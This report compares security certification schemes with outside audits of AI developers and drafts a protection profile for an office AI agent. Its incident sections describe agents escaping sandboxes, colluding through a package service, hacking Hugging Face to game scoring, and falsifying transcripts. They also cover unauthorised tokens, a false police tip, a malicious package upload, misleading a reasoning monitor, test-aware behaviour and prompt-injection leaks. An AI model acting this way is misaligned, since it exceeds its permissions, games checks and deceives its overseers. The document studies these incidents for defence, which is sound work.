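Certificate authorities still choose and pay their auditors, so their audits have the same weakness as those in other vendor-paid schemes. Website certificates differ because browser makers act on behalf of the relying parties, the people who visit websites. Browser makers can inspect almost every certificate an authority issues for public websites, and can stop trusting the authority without asking a court, a regulator or the auditor. The American scheme for certifying products, by comparison, did not collect data on the flaws its laboratories found.

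The logs are useful because each entry is a simple claim that someone can check. Google, for example, knows whether it requested a certificate for google.com. PIN terminals have no similar check, because a terminal with an exposed data wire processes payments the same way as a secure one.

This arrangement gives Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla a great deal of power. One reader of Mozilla's DigiNotar announcement complained that it had acted as "Judge, Jury and Executioner". A Mozilla employee replied that no authority had a right to be on Mozilla's list, and that users who disagreed could choose another browser. That is a fair answer to users but of little help to authorities, because few websites would buy a certificate that Chrome blocks. Google also runs its own authority, so it can remove its competitors. Outsiders can use the public incident reports and debates to judge whether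 Google has good reasons, but they can't overrule it.

Large authorities have some protection because removing them breaks so many websites. Browser makers may therefore be tempted to tolerate more from a large authority than from a small one. Automated renewal should weaken that protection over time by making it easier for websites to switch authorities.

The logs also reveal only failures that produce a certificate. They would not show that a thief had copied a website's private key, or that an authority's servers shared a weak password. At DigiNotar, logs could have exposed the false Google certificate in July, but finding the weaknesses before the break-in would have required inspecting the servers.

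## 2023 to 2026: Outside checks on AI developers' safety claims

Nobody has the power over AI developers that browser makers have over certificate authorities. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access ordinary users have. The evaluators mostly ran one-off tests of models and rarely looked at how companies manage risk.

### Who checks what

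Two taxpayer-funded government institutes test advanced models. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2023. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST. Developers cooperate with both voluntarily. In a few cases they have let government testers read a model's written reasoning and internal company documents, which most private evaluators never see.

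UK AISI has published findings that embarrass both a developer and itself. In August 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test of its hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model was running without its usual safeguards against cyber misuse, and the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Contracts for such evaluations are usually confidential, so it is harder to tell what the institutes have agreed not to publish.

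METR, an American nonprofit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It relies on donations, and its funders include UK AISI. It also earns a little from advising the EU's AI Office. It accepts no money from AI companies and no gifts from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free model access that the companies provide. Its access has ranged from ordinary use of a model to working at a desk in the developer's office.

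Apollo Research, based in London, tests whether models deceive people or pursue hidden aims. Like other private evaluators, it depends on developers for early access to models, and Brundage and colleagues note that some evaluators also depend on developers for funding. Apollo publishes its own research, but the public often learns its findings on new models from the developer's system card. In 2025 Apollo advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic published that advice in the system card for the finished model. In other system cards, developers mention outside evaluators without naming them, so readers can't ask those evaluators what they found.

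Companies can also pay for certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a December 2023 standard that applies the method of ISO 27001 to AI. The company chooses the scope and sets up a management system for AI risks, and a certification body audits its policies and records. The public sees the certificate but not the audit report. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. A certificate is evidence that a company manages AI risks in an orderly way, but not that any particular model is safe.

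AIUC-1, from the start-up AI Underwriting Company, is closer to a product certificate. It covers AI agents, and the vendor pays for a review of its practices and repeated technical tests. Brundage and colleagues, two of whom work for the company, cite it as an example of how insurers could offer better terms to businesses that choose audited AI. An insurer that has to pay claims has a reason to want honest tests, as the founders of Underwriters' Laboratories did, but a company that promotes its own standard also gains when more vendors pass.

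### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in large banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first arrangement, with METR, on 15 October. The company is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

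Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. Сизов (2026) explained in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the company gave up the right to block METR's reports. It can still require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but may not reveal what the company removed.

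These terms are better than most evaluation laboratories have had. When researchers asked APACS for the reports on its PIN terminals, APACS would not even name the country that had licensed the laboratory.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published a month before the terms came out, argues that it is not, because METR lacks independence, staff and authority. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. That is a fair objection to calling METR an auditor, though METR's disclosure also allowed critics to raise it.

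The objection about authority is harder to answer. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, but Anthropic invited METR and can end the arrangement. If METR found a serious danger, it could publish a warning but could not order the company to do anything.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge in September. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

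### Four levels of assurance

A claim that an outside evaluator checked a model could mean anything from three weeks of testing to years of monitoring. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference clear. At each higher level, the auditor takes less on trust. The costs in the table are their rough guesses.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor still takes on trust | Cost |
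|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on and off, and a little internal information | Most of what the company says about its training and practices | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Internal documents, staff in several departments, samples of logs and training data | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | $1 million or more |
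| AAL-3 | Several years | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, tests of the hardware and surprise inspections | That well-studied cryptography holds and nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

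At AAL-1, an auditor might test a system for three weeks and report no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Such an audit can catch obvious dangers and glaring gaps in the documents, but not an undisclosed model. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the examined model is the one customers use. These checks could expose sloppy work or a habit of publishing only favourable results, though probably not a determined fraud.

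Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically and organisationally infeasible for now. They think AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if serious investment begins soon, but they are uncertain about both dates. One obstacle is that auditors need a reliable account of how a company uses its computing power, because otherwise the company could train a model in secret. They want AAL-4 partly for agreements between rival countries, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

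Like the Common Criteria's EALs, the AALs grade the examination, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. But the higher AALs move towards judging the whole company instead of one product. Brundage and colleagues give four ways in which an accurate finding about one part can mislead:

- The auditor examines the well-behaved public model, while staff use a riskier one internally.
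- The company changes a filter, an instruction or the tools a model can use, and the tested configuration no longer exists.
- A model refuses harmful requests in a chat but assists with them when it works as part of an agent that takes many small steps.
- The public service is secure, but a thief can copy the model from a poorly protected research computer and run it without any safeguards.

The certified IBM processor that researchers broke through its software had much the same trouble as the third case, and Windows NT the second.

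### METR's review of a misalignment claim

The most instructive outside check so far concerns a claim about behaviour, the kind that fits security certification least well. In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), which spends 186 pages on the dangers its models posed between February and July. Among these is misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The company rated the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment as low. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the previous rating was "very low".

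Anthropic set out its case as eight claims, much like the diagram that Graydon and Kelly had to construct from the Common Criteria. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the skills to do harm unnoticed. The next three are that the kinds of misalignment Anthropic knew about would do little harm, that a severe kind affecting everything a model does was very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that a severe kind appearing only in certain situations posed little expected harm. Two more are that safeguards would probably stop most of the harm if those judgements were wrong. The last two are that the company had considered the right threats, and that there was little risk that someone had deliberately made a model misaligned.

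Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. They began before the October arrangement and had much less access. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, which contained material missing from the public one, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither. METR made only small changes in response to the company's comments.

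METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based partly on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

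METR's reason for agreeing with the low risk rating matters as much as its agreement. If the risk is low because of Anthropic's safeguards and training, they might also protect people from the next model, but if it is low because current models lack the ability to cause harm, the low rating could become wrong as soon as a more capable model arrives.

The review also shows the limits of working from the developer's own account. Jurkovic and colleagues could find weak reasoning in the report, but could not learn from it what Anthropic had left out. Brundage and colleagues counted an earlier METR review of an Anthropic report among the first AAL-1 audits, and at that level an auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. The veto is a further problem, even though Anthropic did not use it, because the public may never hear of a review that a company blocks.

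### The same pattern in earlier reviews

METR had reached similar mixed verdicts before. In March 2026, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak (METR, 2026). METR mainly worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test, and METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided to release the model.

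In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the company's report alone. In both cases, Anthropic revised its report after METR saw it. METR reviewed both versions but told readers to rely on its review of the original. This practice is useful because buyers of certified products usually see only the end result of a vendor's exchanges with its laboratory.

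These reviews support Anthropic's conclusions more than they support its arguments, possibly because nobody has settled what a good argument would look like. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, made this point in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She wrote that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims that an outsider can clearly verify or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A model that scores well on alignment tests may have learned only to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing".

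Visa had written down what a PIN terminal had to withstand, so a laboratory could show that the terminals failed. METR had no such list against which to judge Anthropic's misalignment argument. It could call the argument inadequate, but Anthropic had not broken any agreed rule by making it.

### More access, more redactions

On 5 November METR published its first assessments based on much deeper access. It had spent part of October studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the work.

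Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it did so to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since helping rivals go faster could increase the danger as well as hurt Anthropic's business, but outsiders can't tell which concern was behind any particular redaction. METR did publish a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Buyers of certified products seldom get that much information. Under the Common Criteria, for instance, vendors could argue that a flaw did not count and give their reasons only in a confidential analysis.

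Deeper access also led METR to disagree with Anthropic on a point where the company's report alone might not have given it enough evidence. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had now met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The filing does not show whether METR's review influenced the decision.

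Comparisons between companies are rarer. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a month-long pilot on the risks from agents that they use internally. METR stated that none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marked. A shared examination like this is more useful to a buyer or regulator than four reports in which each developer chooses its own questions.

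### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even an evaluator with a company laptop depends on what employees are willing to say. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

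The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had told staff about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company may reasonably ask staff to share secrets with an evaluator only through approved channels, and an employee might break that rule while trying to help with a legitimate assessment. Outsiders would need to see the rules and the messages to judge. Whoever is right, other employees who are unsure what they may tell METR now have a reason to say less.

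FedRAMP faced a similar problem when it encouraged assessors to give confidential warnings about their paying clients. A written list of what employees may tell an evaluator, agreed before the work starts, would protect the company's secrets and its staff.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now apply to the largest developers. They rely mainly on companies to assess and describe themselves, and none creates a certificate.

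The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. They should also have independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. The second exception could apply often, because few organisations have the skills to test these models.

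California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Large developers have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. When they release a new model, they have to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing it. The law does not require an outside audit, so a developer can truthfully report that outside evaluators played no part. It does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This makes it riskier for developers to falsify their self-attestations, much as a senior official's yearly declaration does for American defence contractors.

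New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and is due to take effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

The rules also differ in what they cover. Brundage and colleagues judge that the European code fully covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, while the two state laws fully cover only information security. The state laws leave out harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, which the European code partly covers.

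### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outsider to assess it too, and have a committee of independent directors oversee everyone involved.

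The two-page accord contained no dates. In December the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Date | What each company promised to do by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own model safety team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical safeguards |
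| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those safeguards and, if possible, convene the independent directors' committee to review compliance |

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. It sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The standards are internal, so each company can choose what its auditor measures it against, as vendors did when they wrote their own security targets. The auditor may arrive a month before the standards are in place. This could help if the company lets the auditor help strengthen them, but the auditor could also start by approving whatever the company already does.

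Under the four layers, the auditor's findings go to the board committee, and nobody is required to publish them. The layers also don't specify how much access an auditor needs. OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling the accord, but Mowshowitz thinks they fall short of what Altman pledged. So a company may be able to meet the deadline with a fairly limited engagement. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and they acknowledge in the accord that some of its measures might later become law.

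### Which industries to copy

Those who want AI audits disagree less about the need for outsiders than about which outsiders to imitate. Anthropic's comparison with bank supervisors emphasises daily access. Brundage and colleagues draw on four other fields:

- Food and consumer product testing has examiners check a product at several stages. It also shows how far distrust can spread, as it did after the Chinese milk scandal of 2008.
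- Aviation examines whole systems and requires companies to report incidents. But the Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed what can happen when a regulator lets a manufacturer certify too much of its own work.
- Penetration testers attack a system creatively instead of following a checklist, then help the owner to repair it.
- Financial auditors routinely read a company's secrets and publish a conclusion. They also missed the frauds at Enron and Wirecard, and the public still expects more from an audit than auditors promise.

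Financial auditing is the closest match for checking what a company says about itself, but financial auditors have detailed accounting rules to apply. Penetration testing needs fewer agreed rules and suits claims about safeguards, but its results depend heavily on who is on the team, as James P. Anderson warned in 1972. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said of the METR arrangement that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

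The four fields do not include government certification of security products, although governments have spent decades using it to try to turn vendors' claims about complex software into something buyers can trust. In 2025 Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, looked to that history for lessons about AI and called security testing "at best a partial success". That seems about right, though perhaps generous for large operating systems. Security laboratories did best on small products with precise requirements, such as smartcards, whereas AI evaluators currently work with large systems and imprecise requirements.

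## 2026: Writing a protection profile for an AI agent

A protection profile for AI agents would give evaluators firmer requirements to test against. No standards body has issued the example below, and its numbers are invented. The profile covers an agent that reads an office worker's email, browses the web and runs code. The worker might ask it to find a supplier's invoices, look up the supplier's current prices and calculate the difference.

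### What the laboratory examines

The profile has to list what each vendor must state in its security target. The name of the model is not enough.

| Part of the target | What the vendor must state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version and settings, including how long it may reason about a task | The release of 1 September, at medium reasoning effort |
| Instructions | The full text that the vendor gives the model before the worker's request | A four-page text, identified by its digital fingerprint |
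| Tools | Every kind of action the agent can request | Read and send email, open web pages, submit forms, run code in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) |
| Permissions | The accounts, files and services within reach | One worker's mailbox and one shared folder; no payments |
| Monitoring | What checks the agent's actions, and what it can stop | A separate program that reviews each action before it happens, and a log that the agent cannot change |

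Small differences in this table can matter a lot. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how readily a model attacks the computers around it during hacking exercises. The attack rate could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. A result for the bare model would therefore be a poor guide to the product, and vice versa.

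### Threats from real incidents

OpenAI built that test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The company had been measuring several models' hacking ability with a set of exercises called ExploitGym. The agents worked in sandboxes without general internet access, but they could install software through an internal package service. They found previously unknown flaws in that service and used it to reach the internet. They then got into Hugging Face's systems, partly with login credentials that users had left exposed online.

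METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have worked separately, used the package service as a message board. Around 700 of them joined the attack.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the exercises discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents had already worked out the secret data that an exercise asked for, but they wrongly assumed in their reasoning that the scoring program would also check how they got it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scoring. One agent noted in its written reasoning that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, but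 it went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Some agents refused to take part.

An office worker would not normally ask an agent to hack anything, and OpenAI had turned off many of its usual safeguards for the exercises. The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) are closer to office work. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website (Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) includes the police's response). In another case, Claude obtained vote counts from the state of Georgia without paying the usual fee, by requesting an access token that nobody had authorised it to use (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation*).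 Claude also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool.

Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and described most of the cases as "persistence", meaning Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. These cases help a profile's author decide which threats to include, but they don't show how common those threats are. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of test runs in which they occurred.

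Outsiders pose another threat. An assistant that can see private data and read web pages may follow hostile instructions on a page and send the data to whoever wrote them. In *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, Willison describes one defence, which lets Claude's web tool open only addresses that the user typed or that a search returned. A researcher, Ayush Paul, found a loophole in this defence.

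### Objectives, requirements and tests

| Threat | Objective | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email or web page tells the agent to send out private data | Take orders only from the worker | Send email only to addresses the worker has approved; open only web addresses the worker typed or a search returned | Give the agent hostile emails and pages; try to get forbidden addresses past the check |
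| The agent meets an obstacle and works around it | Stop and report | When a site demands a fee, login or token that the agent does not have, end the task and tell the worker | Set tasks that have no permitted solution |
| The agent submits something false or irreversible | Leave the decision to a person | Show the worker the exact text and wait for approval before submitting any form | Set tasks that lead to realistic forms; try to submit one without approval |
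| The agent uses a password it finds in a file | Use only the credentials it was given | Make the tools reject any credential that is not on the permissions list | Leave working passwords for test accounts in emails and files |
| Code in the sandbox reaches other systems | Contain the code, and notice if containment fails | Block all connections except to one package service; have a second, separate control block and report any others | Have specialists try to break out; then turn off the first control and see whether the second works |
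| Another agent gives the agent orders | Take orders only from the worker | Give each agent separate storage; ignore instructions from other agents | Plant messages that appear to come from a colleague's agent |
| The agent falsifies its own records | Keep a reliable log | Have the tools write the log to a system the agent cannot reach | Compare the log with the laboratory's own recording |

The last threat is plausible because Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

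Ordinary software can enforce most of these requirements. For example, an email program can refuse to send messages to unapproved addresses, whatever the model requests. The laboratory can test such a limit without the model by writing a simple program that requests a series of forbidden actions, much like entering wrong PINs on a keypad. Paul's loophole shows that these limits can fail, but a vendor can fix a loophole and the laboratory can check the fix.

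The second requirement, to stop at an obstacle, is different because it depends on what the model does. No simple rule can tell a clever but legitimate solution from a forbidden workaround in every case, so the laboratory can only set many tasks and count the failures. It helps to define failures concretely, as Anthropic's alignment researchers recommend. Their examples include altering a record and hiding a change to a program.

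### Assumptions that would empty the profile

A vendor could pass easily if the agent's profile made the wrong assumptions. The profile for Windows 2000 assumed roughly that users are not hostile. An employer might accept that assumption for the worker who gives the agent its tasks, but the agent also reads text from anyone who can send an email or publish a web page. If the laboratory counted those people as users, it would never test the agent with a hostile message. The profile should therefore limit the assumption to the worker and treat text from any other source as potentially hostile.

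Assuming that the sandbox holds would remove the fifth row of tests. But OpenAI had tested its sandbox before July, and the agents still got out. A sandbox can also fail because someone set it up incorrectly. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude broke into real systems during hacking exercises built by an outside company. The instructions in each exercise said that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. When Anthropic reviewed recent tests inside its own sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking out, but it found configuration mistakes that models had used. The laboratory should therefore examine the sandbox as customers will receive it, including its settings.

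The assumption "the agent tries to follow its instructions", which older profiles didn't need, would do the most damage in this one. It would exclude nearly everything that went wrong in July from the evaluation, so the laboratory would test only whether outsiders can trick the agent.

A worker who sees 40 approval requests a day will probably start approving them without reading, so the profile also should not assume that the worker reads every one. *Assurance and Sustainability* describes guidance that makers of medical devices should try to reduce hazards, not just list them in a leaflet, and should understand how people are likely to use and misuse the device. For an agent, the laboratory could mix some obviously wrong requests with genuine ones and count how many of the wrong ones office workers approve.

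The profile still has to make assumptions, but they could be ones a buyer can check, such as that the company's email server works and that an administrator has set the permissions listed in the security target.

### What 3,000 clean runs prove

Suppose the laboratory gives the agent 3,000 tasks and it never does anything forbidden. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The highest failure rate that is still consistent with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

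(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

For 3,000 runs, the limit is 0.1%. If customers give the agent 100,000 tasks a day, it could still fail up to 100 times a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the laboratory would need 300,000 clean runs.

This calculation also assumes the vendor gets only one attempt. An agent that fails 0.1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the vendor can resubmit it unchanged, the chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts is just over 50%. The laboratory should therefore publish every attempt, and the profile should prevent vendors from splitting attempts across laboratories and showing buyers only the best result.

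The runs may not be independent either. In one of the incidents Anthropic investigated, Claude Opus 4.7 attempted the same exercise four times and attacked the same real company each time. If the laboratory's 3,000 runs consist of 30 scenarios run 100 times each, and every run of a scenario ends the same way, it has in effect made only 30 observations, and the limit is about 10%. In July, the agents' message board created another kind of dependence, because a trick one agent discovered could spread to hundreds of others.

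Conditions also change after the test. A customer might connect a new tool or give the agent much longer tasks. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved 10 to 34 hours of work, so a laboratory that only set ten-minute tasks could easily have missed the problem. A laboratory cannot calculate the failure rate on long tasks from a low failure rate on short ones.

Attackers break the independence assumption most thoroughly, because they do not choose tasks at random. They look for an email that works and then send it to everyone. Anderson's arithmetic on bugs also applies to hostile emails. In his example, a defender who worked 10,000 times as long as the attacker had only a 1% chance of finding the same bug. Suppose 1,000 different tricks would fool the agent, and each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of finding any particular one. An attempt then works 0.1% of the time, a rate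 that 3,000 clean runs barely rule out. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts can expect one to work.

A laboratory that makes 100,000 attempts would find about 95 of the tricks. If the vendor fixes all 95, about 905 remain, and the attacker's expected number of successes falls only from 1 to about 0.9. An attacker who finds a trick that works can then use it on every customer.

This example is somewhat pessimistic. Retraining a model to resist one trick may also protect it against similar ones, and limiting where the agent can send email reduces the harm from all of them. That is a strong reason to rely on such limits wherever possible and to use counts of clean runs only for what the limits cannot cover.

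### When an agent recognises a test

Unlike a smartcard, an AI agent may pick up signs that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. METR had this worry about Claude Opus 4.6.

The effect can also go the other way. In the most serious of Anthropic's four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic reran the model from various points in the transcript with clearer evidence, which made little difference until it was unambiguous.

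Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world. A laboratory would have the same difficulty applying its test results, whether the model passed or failed.

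Asking the model does not reliably solve this problem. Mythos 5 more readily acknowledged that its actions might have caused harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Its reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's new monitors, an AI that reads a model's reasoning after the event. The monitor would have missed the incident because it accepted the claim that the environment was simulated. The monitor in the profile should therefore judge the agent's actions as well as its explanations.

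A further problem is that NIAP's profiles include their test procedures, which an agent with web access could read. In July, some of OpenAI's agents found the ExploitGym paper and its code online, and used them to work out how the exercise might be scored. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria from this kind of gaming. The profile could publish its requirements and one sample of each kind of task, while laboratories share a confidential pool of other tasks and replace them regularly. Smartcard laboratories already share documents on attack methods. But buyers could not check for themselves whether the hidden tasks were any good.

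Tests of the limits placed on an agent avoid most of these problems. For example, a mail program that rejects unapproved addresses will do so whether or not the model recognises that it is being tested.

### Model, product and deployment

Many products use the same few models, so evaluating each model once would save a lot of work. Smartcard evaluators do this with chips. For agents, one laboratory could examine the model, another could examine the office product built on it, and someone could then check each customer's installation.

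Composite evaluation works for smartcards because the passport software does not normally change how the chip behaves. But an agent's instructions and tools change how its model behaves, by more than a hundredfold in OpenAI's test. The second laboratory therefore can't reuse the first one's failure rates and would have to repeat the behaviour tests on the finished product.

Testing the model alone is still useful for finding problems. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1 of 100 runs on its own, and in 1 of 10,000 runs inside the product. A laboratory that tested only the product, with 3,000 runs, would have about a three in four chance of seeing no failures. If it had already tested the model, it would know what to look for and could design harder tasks around that behavior.

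It would make sense for the model's developer to supply the exact version, a record of known failures, and guidance on which safeguards the model needs. The product's laboratory would check that the vendor followed this guidance, the step that went wrong with the Athena smartcard. It would also test the limits and repeat the behaviour tests. The customer's administrator could then compare the agent's actual permissions with the list in the security target, because an agent certified for one mailbox might otherwise end up with access to the whole company's files.

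### Existing drafts

Parts of such a profile already exist. In August 2025 NIST proposed sets of security controls for AI systems, adapted from its catalogue for federal computers, with separate sets for single agents and groups of agents. In early 2026 CAISI asked the public how to secure agents and started an initiative on agent standards. OWASP, a nonprofit known for its list of common flaws in web software, published a list of ten major risks for agents in December 2025, starting with attackers who redirect an agent's goals. ETSI has written baseline security requirements for AI models and systems in general.

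The OWASP list could help a profile's author choose threats, and NIST's controls could supply some of the requirements. But organisations adapt NIST's controls to their own circumstances, so two vendors that both follow them could still be hard to compare. Among the industry schemes, AIUC-1 comes closest to a profile.

### Is it too soon?

The main argument for waiting is that nobody yet knows the threats well enough. A profile written in June 2026 would probably have left out agents that organise themselves through a package service. Anthropic concedes that its testing before release had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. It considers building tests that represent how a model behaves in use to be an open research problem. Cotra's objection to the word "auditing" applies here too.

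A profile can also direct effort towards outdated threats. *Assurance and Sustainability* gives the example of high-security locks. In 2000, a laboratory might have required a lock to resist picking for ten minutes but not tested it for bumping, a way of knocking a lock open that had become a major threat by 2010. Agents are changing much faster than locks, so a profile for them could become outdated sooner.

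But companies are buying agents now and have little basis for comparing them, because the available figures come from different tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs, while OpenAI reports how much a rate fell in its own test. A buyer cannot tell from these numbers which company's agent is safer in an office. Without a common profile, vendors will also keep choosing what to measure.

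Each argument is right about a different part of the profile. The limits on email, credentials, forms and network connections address problems that security engineers have understood for decades, and laboratories could start testing them now as pass or fail. Nobody knows enough about agents' behaviour to justify a pass mark for it, so the laboratory could instead publish how often each agent fails on a common set of tasks. If one agent worked around an obstacle in 2 of 3,000 runs and another in 11, a buyer would have some reason to prefer the first. That comparison could still mislead if one agent was better at recognising tests.

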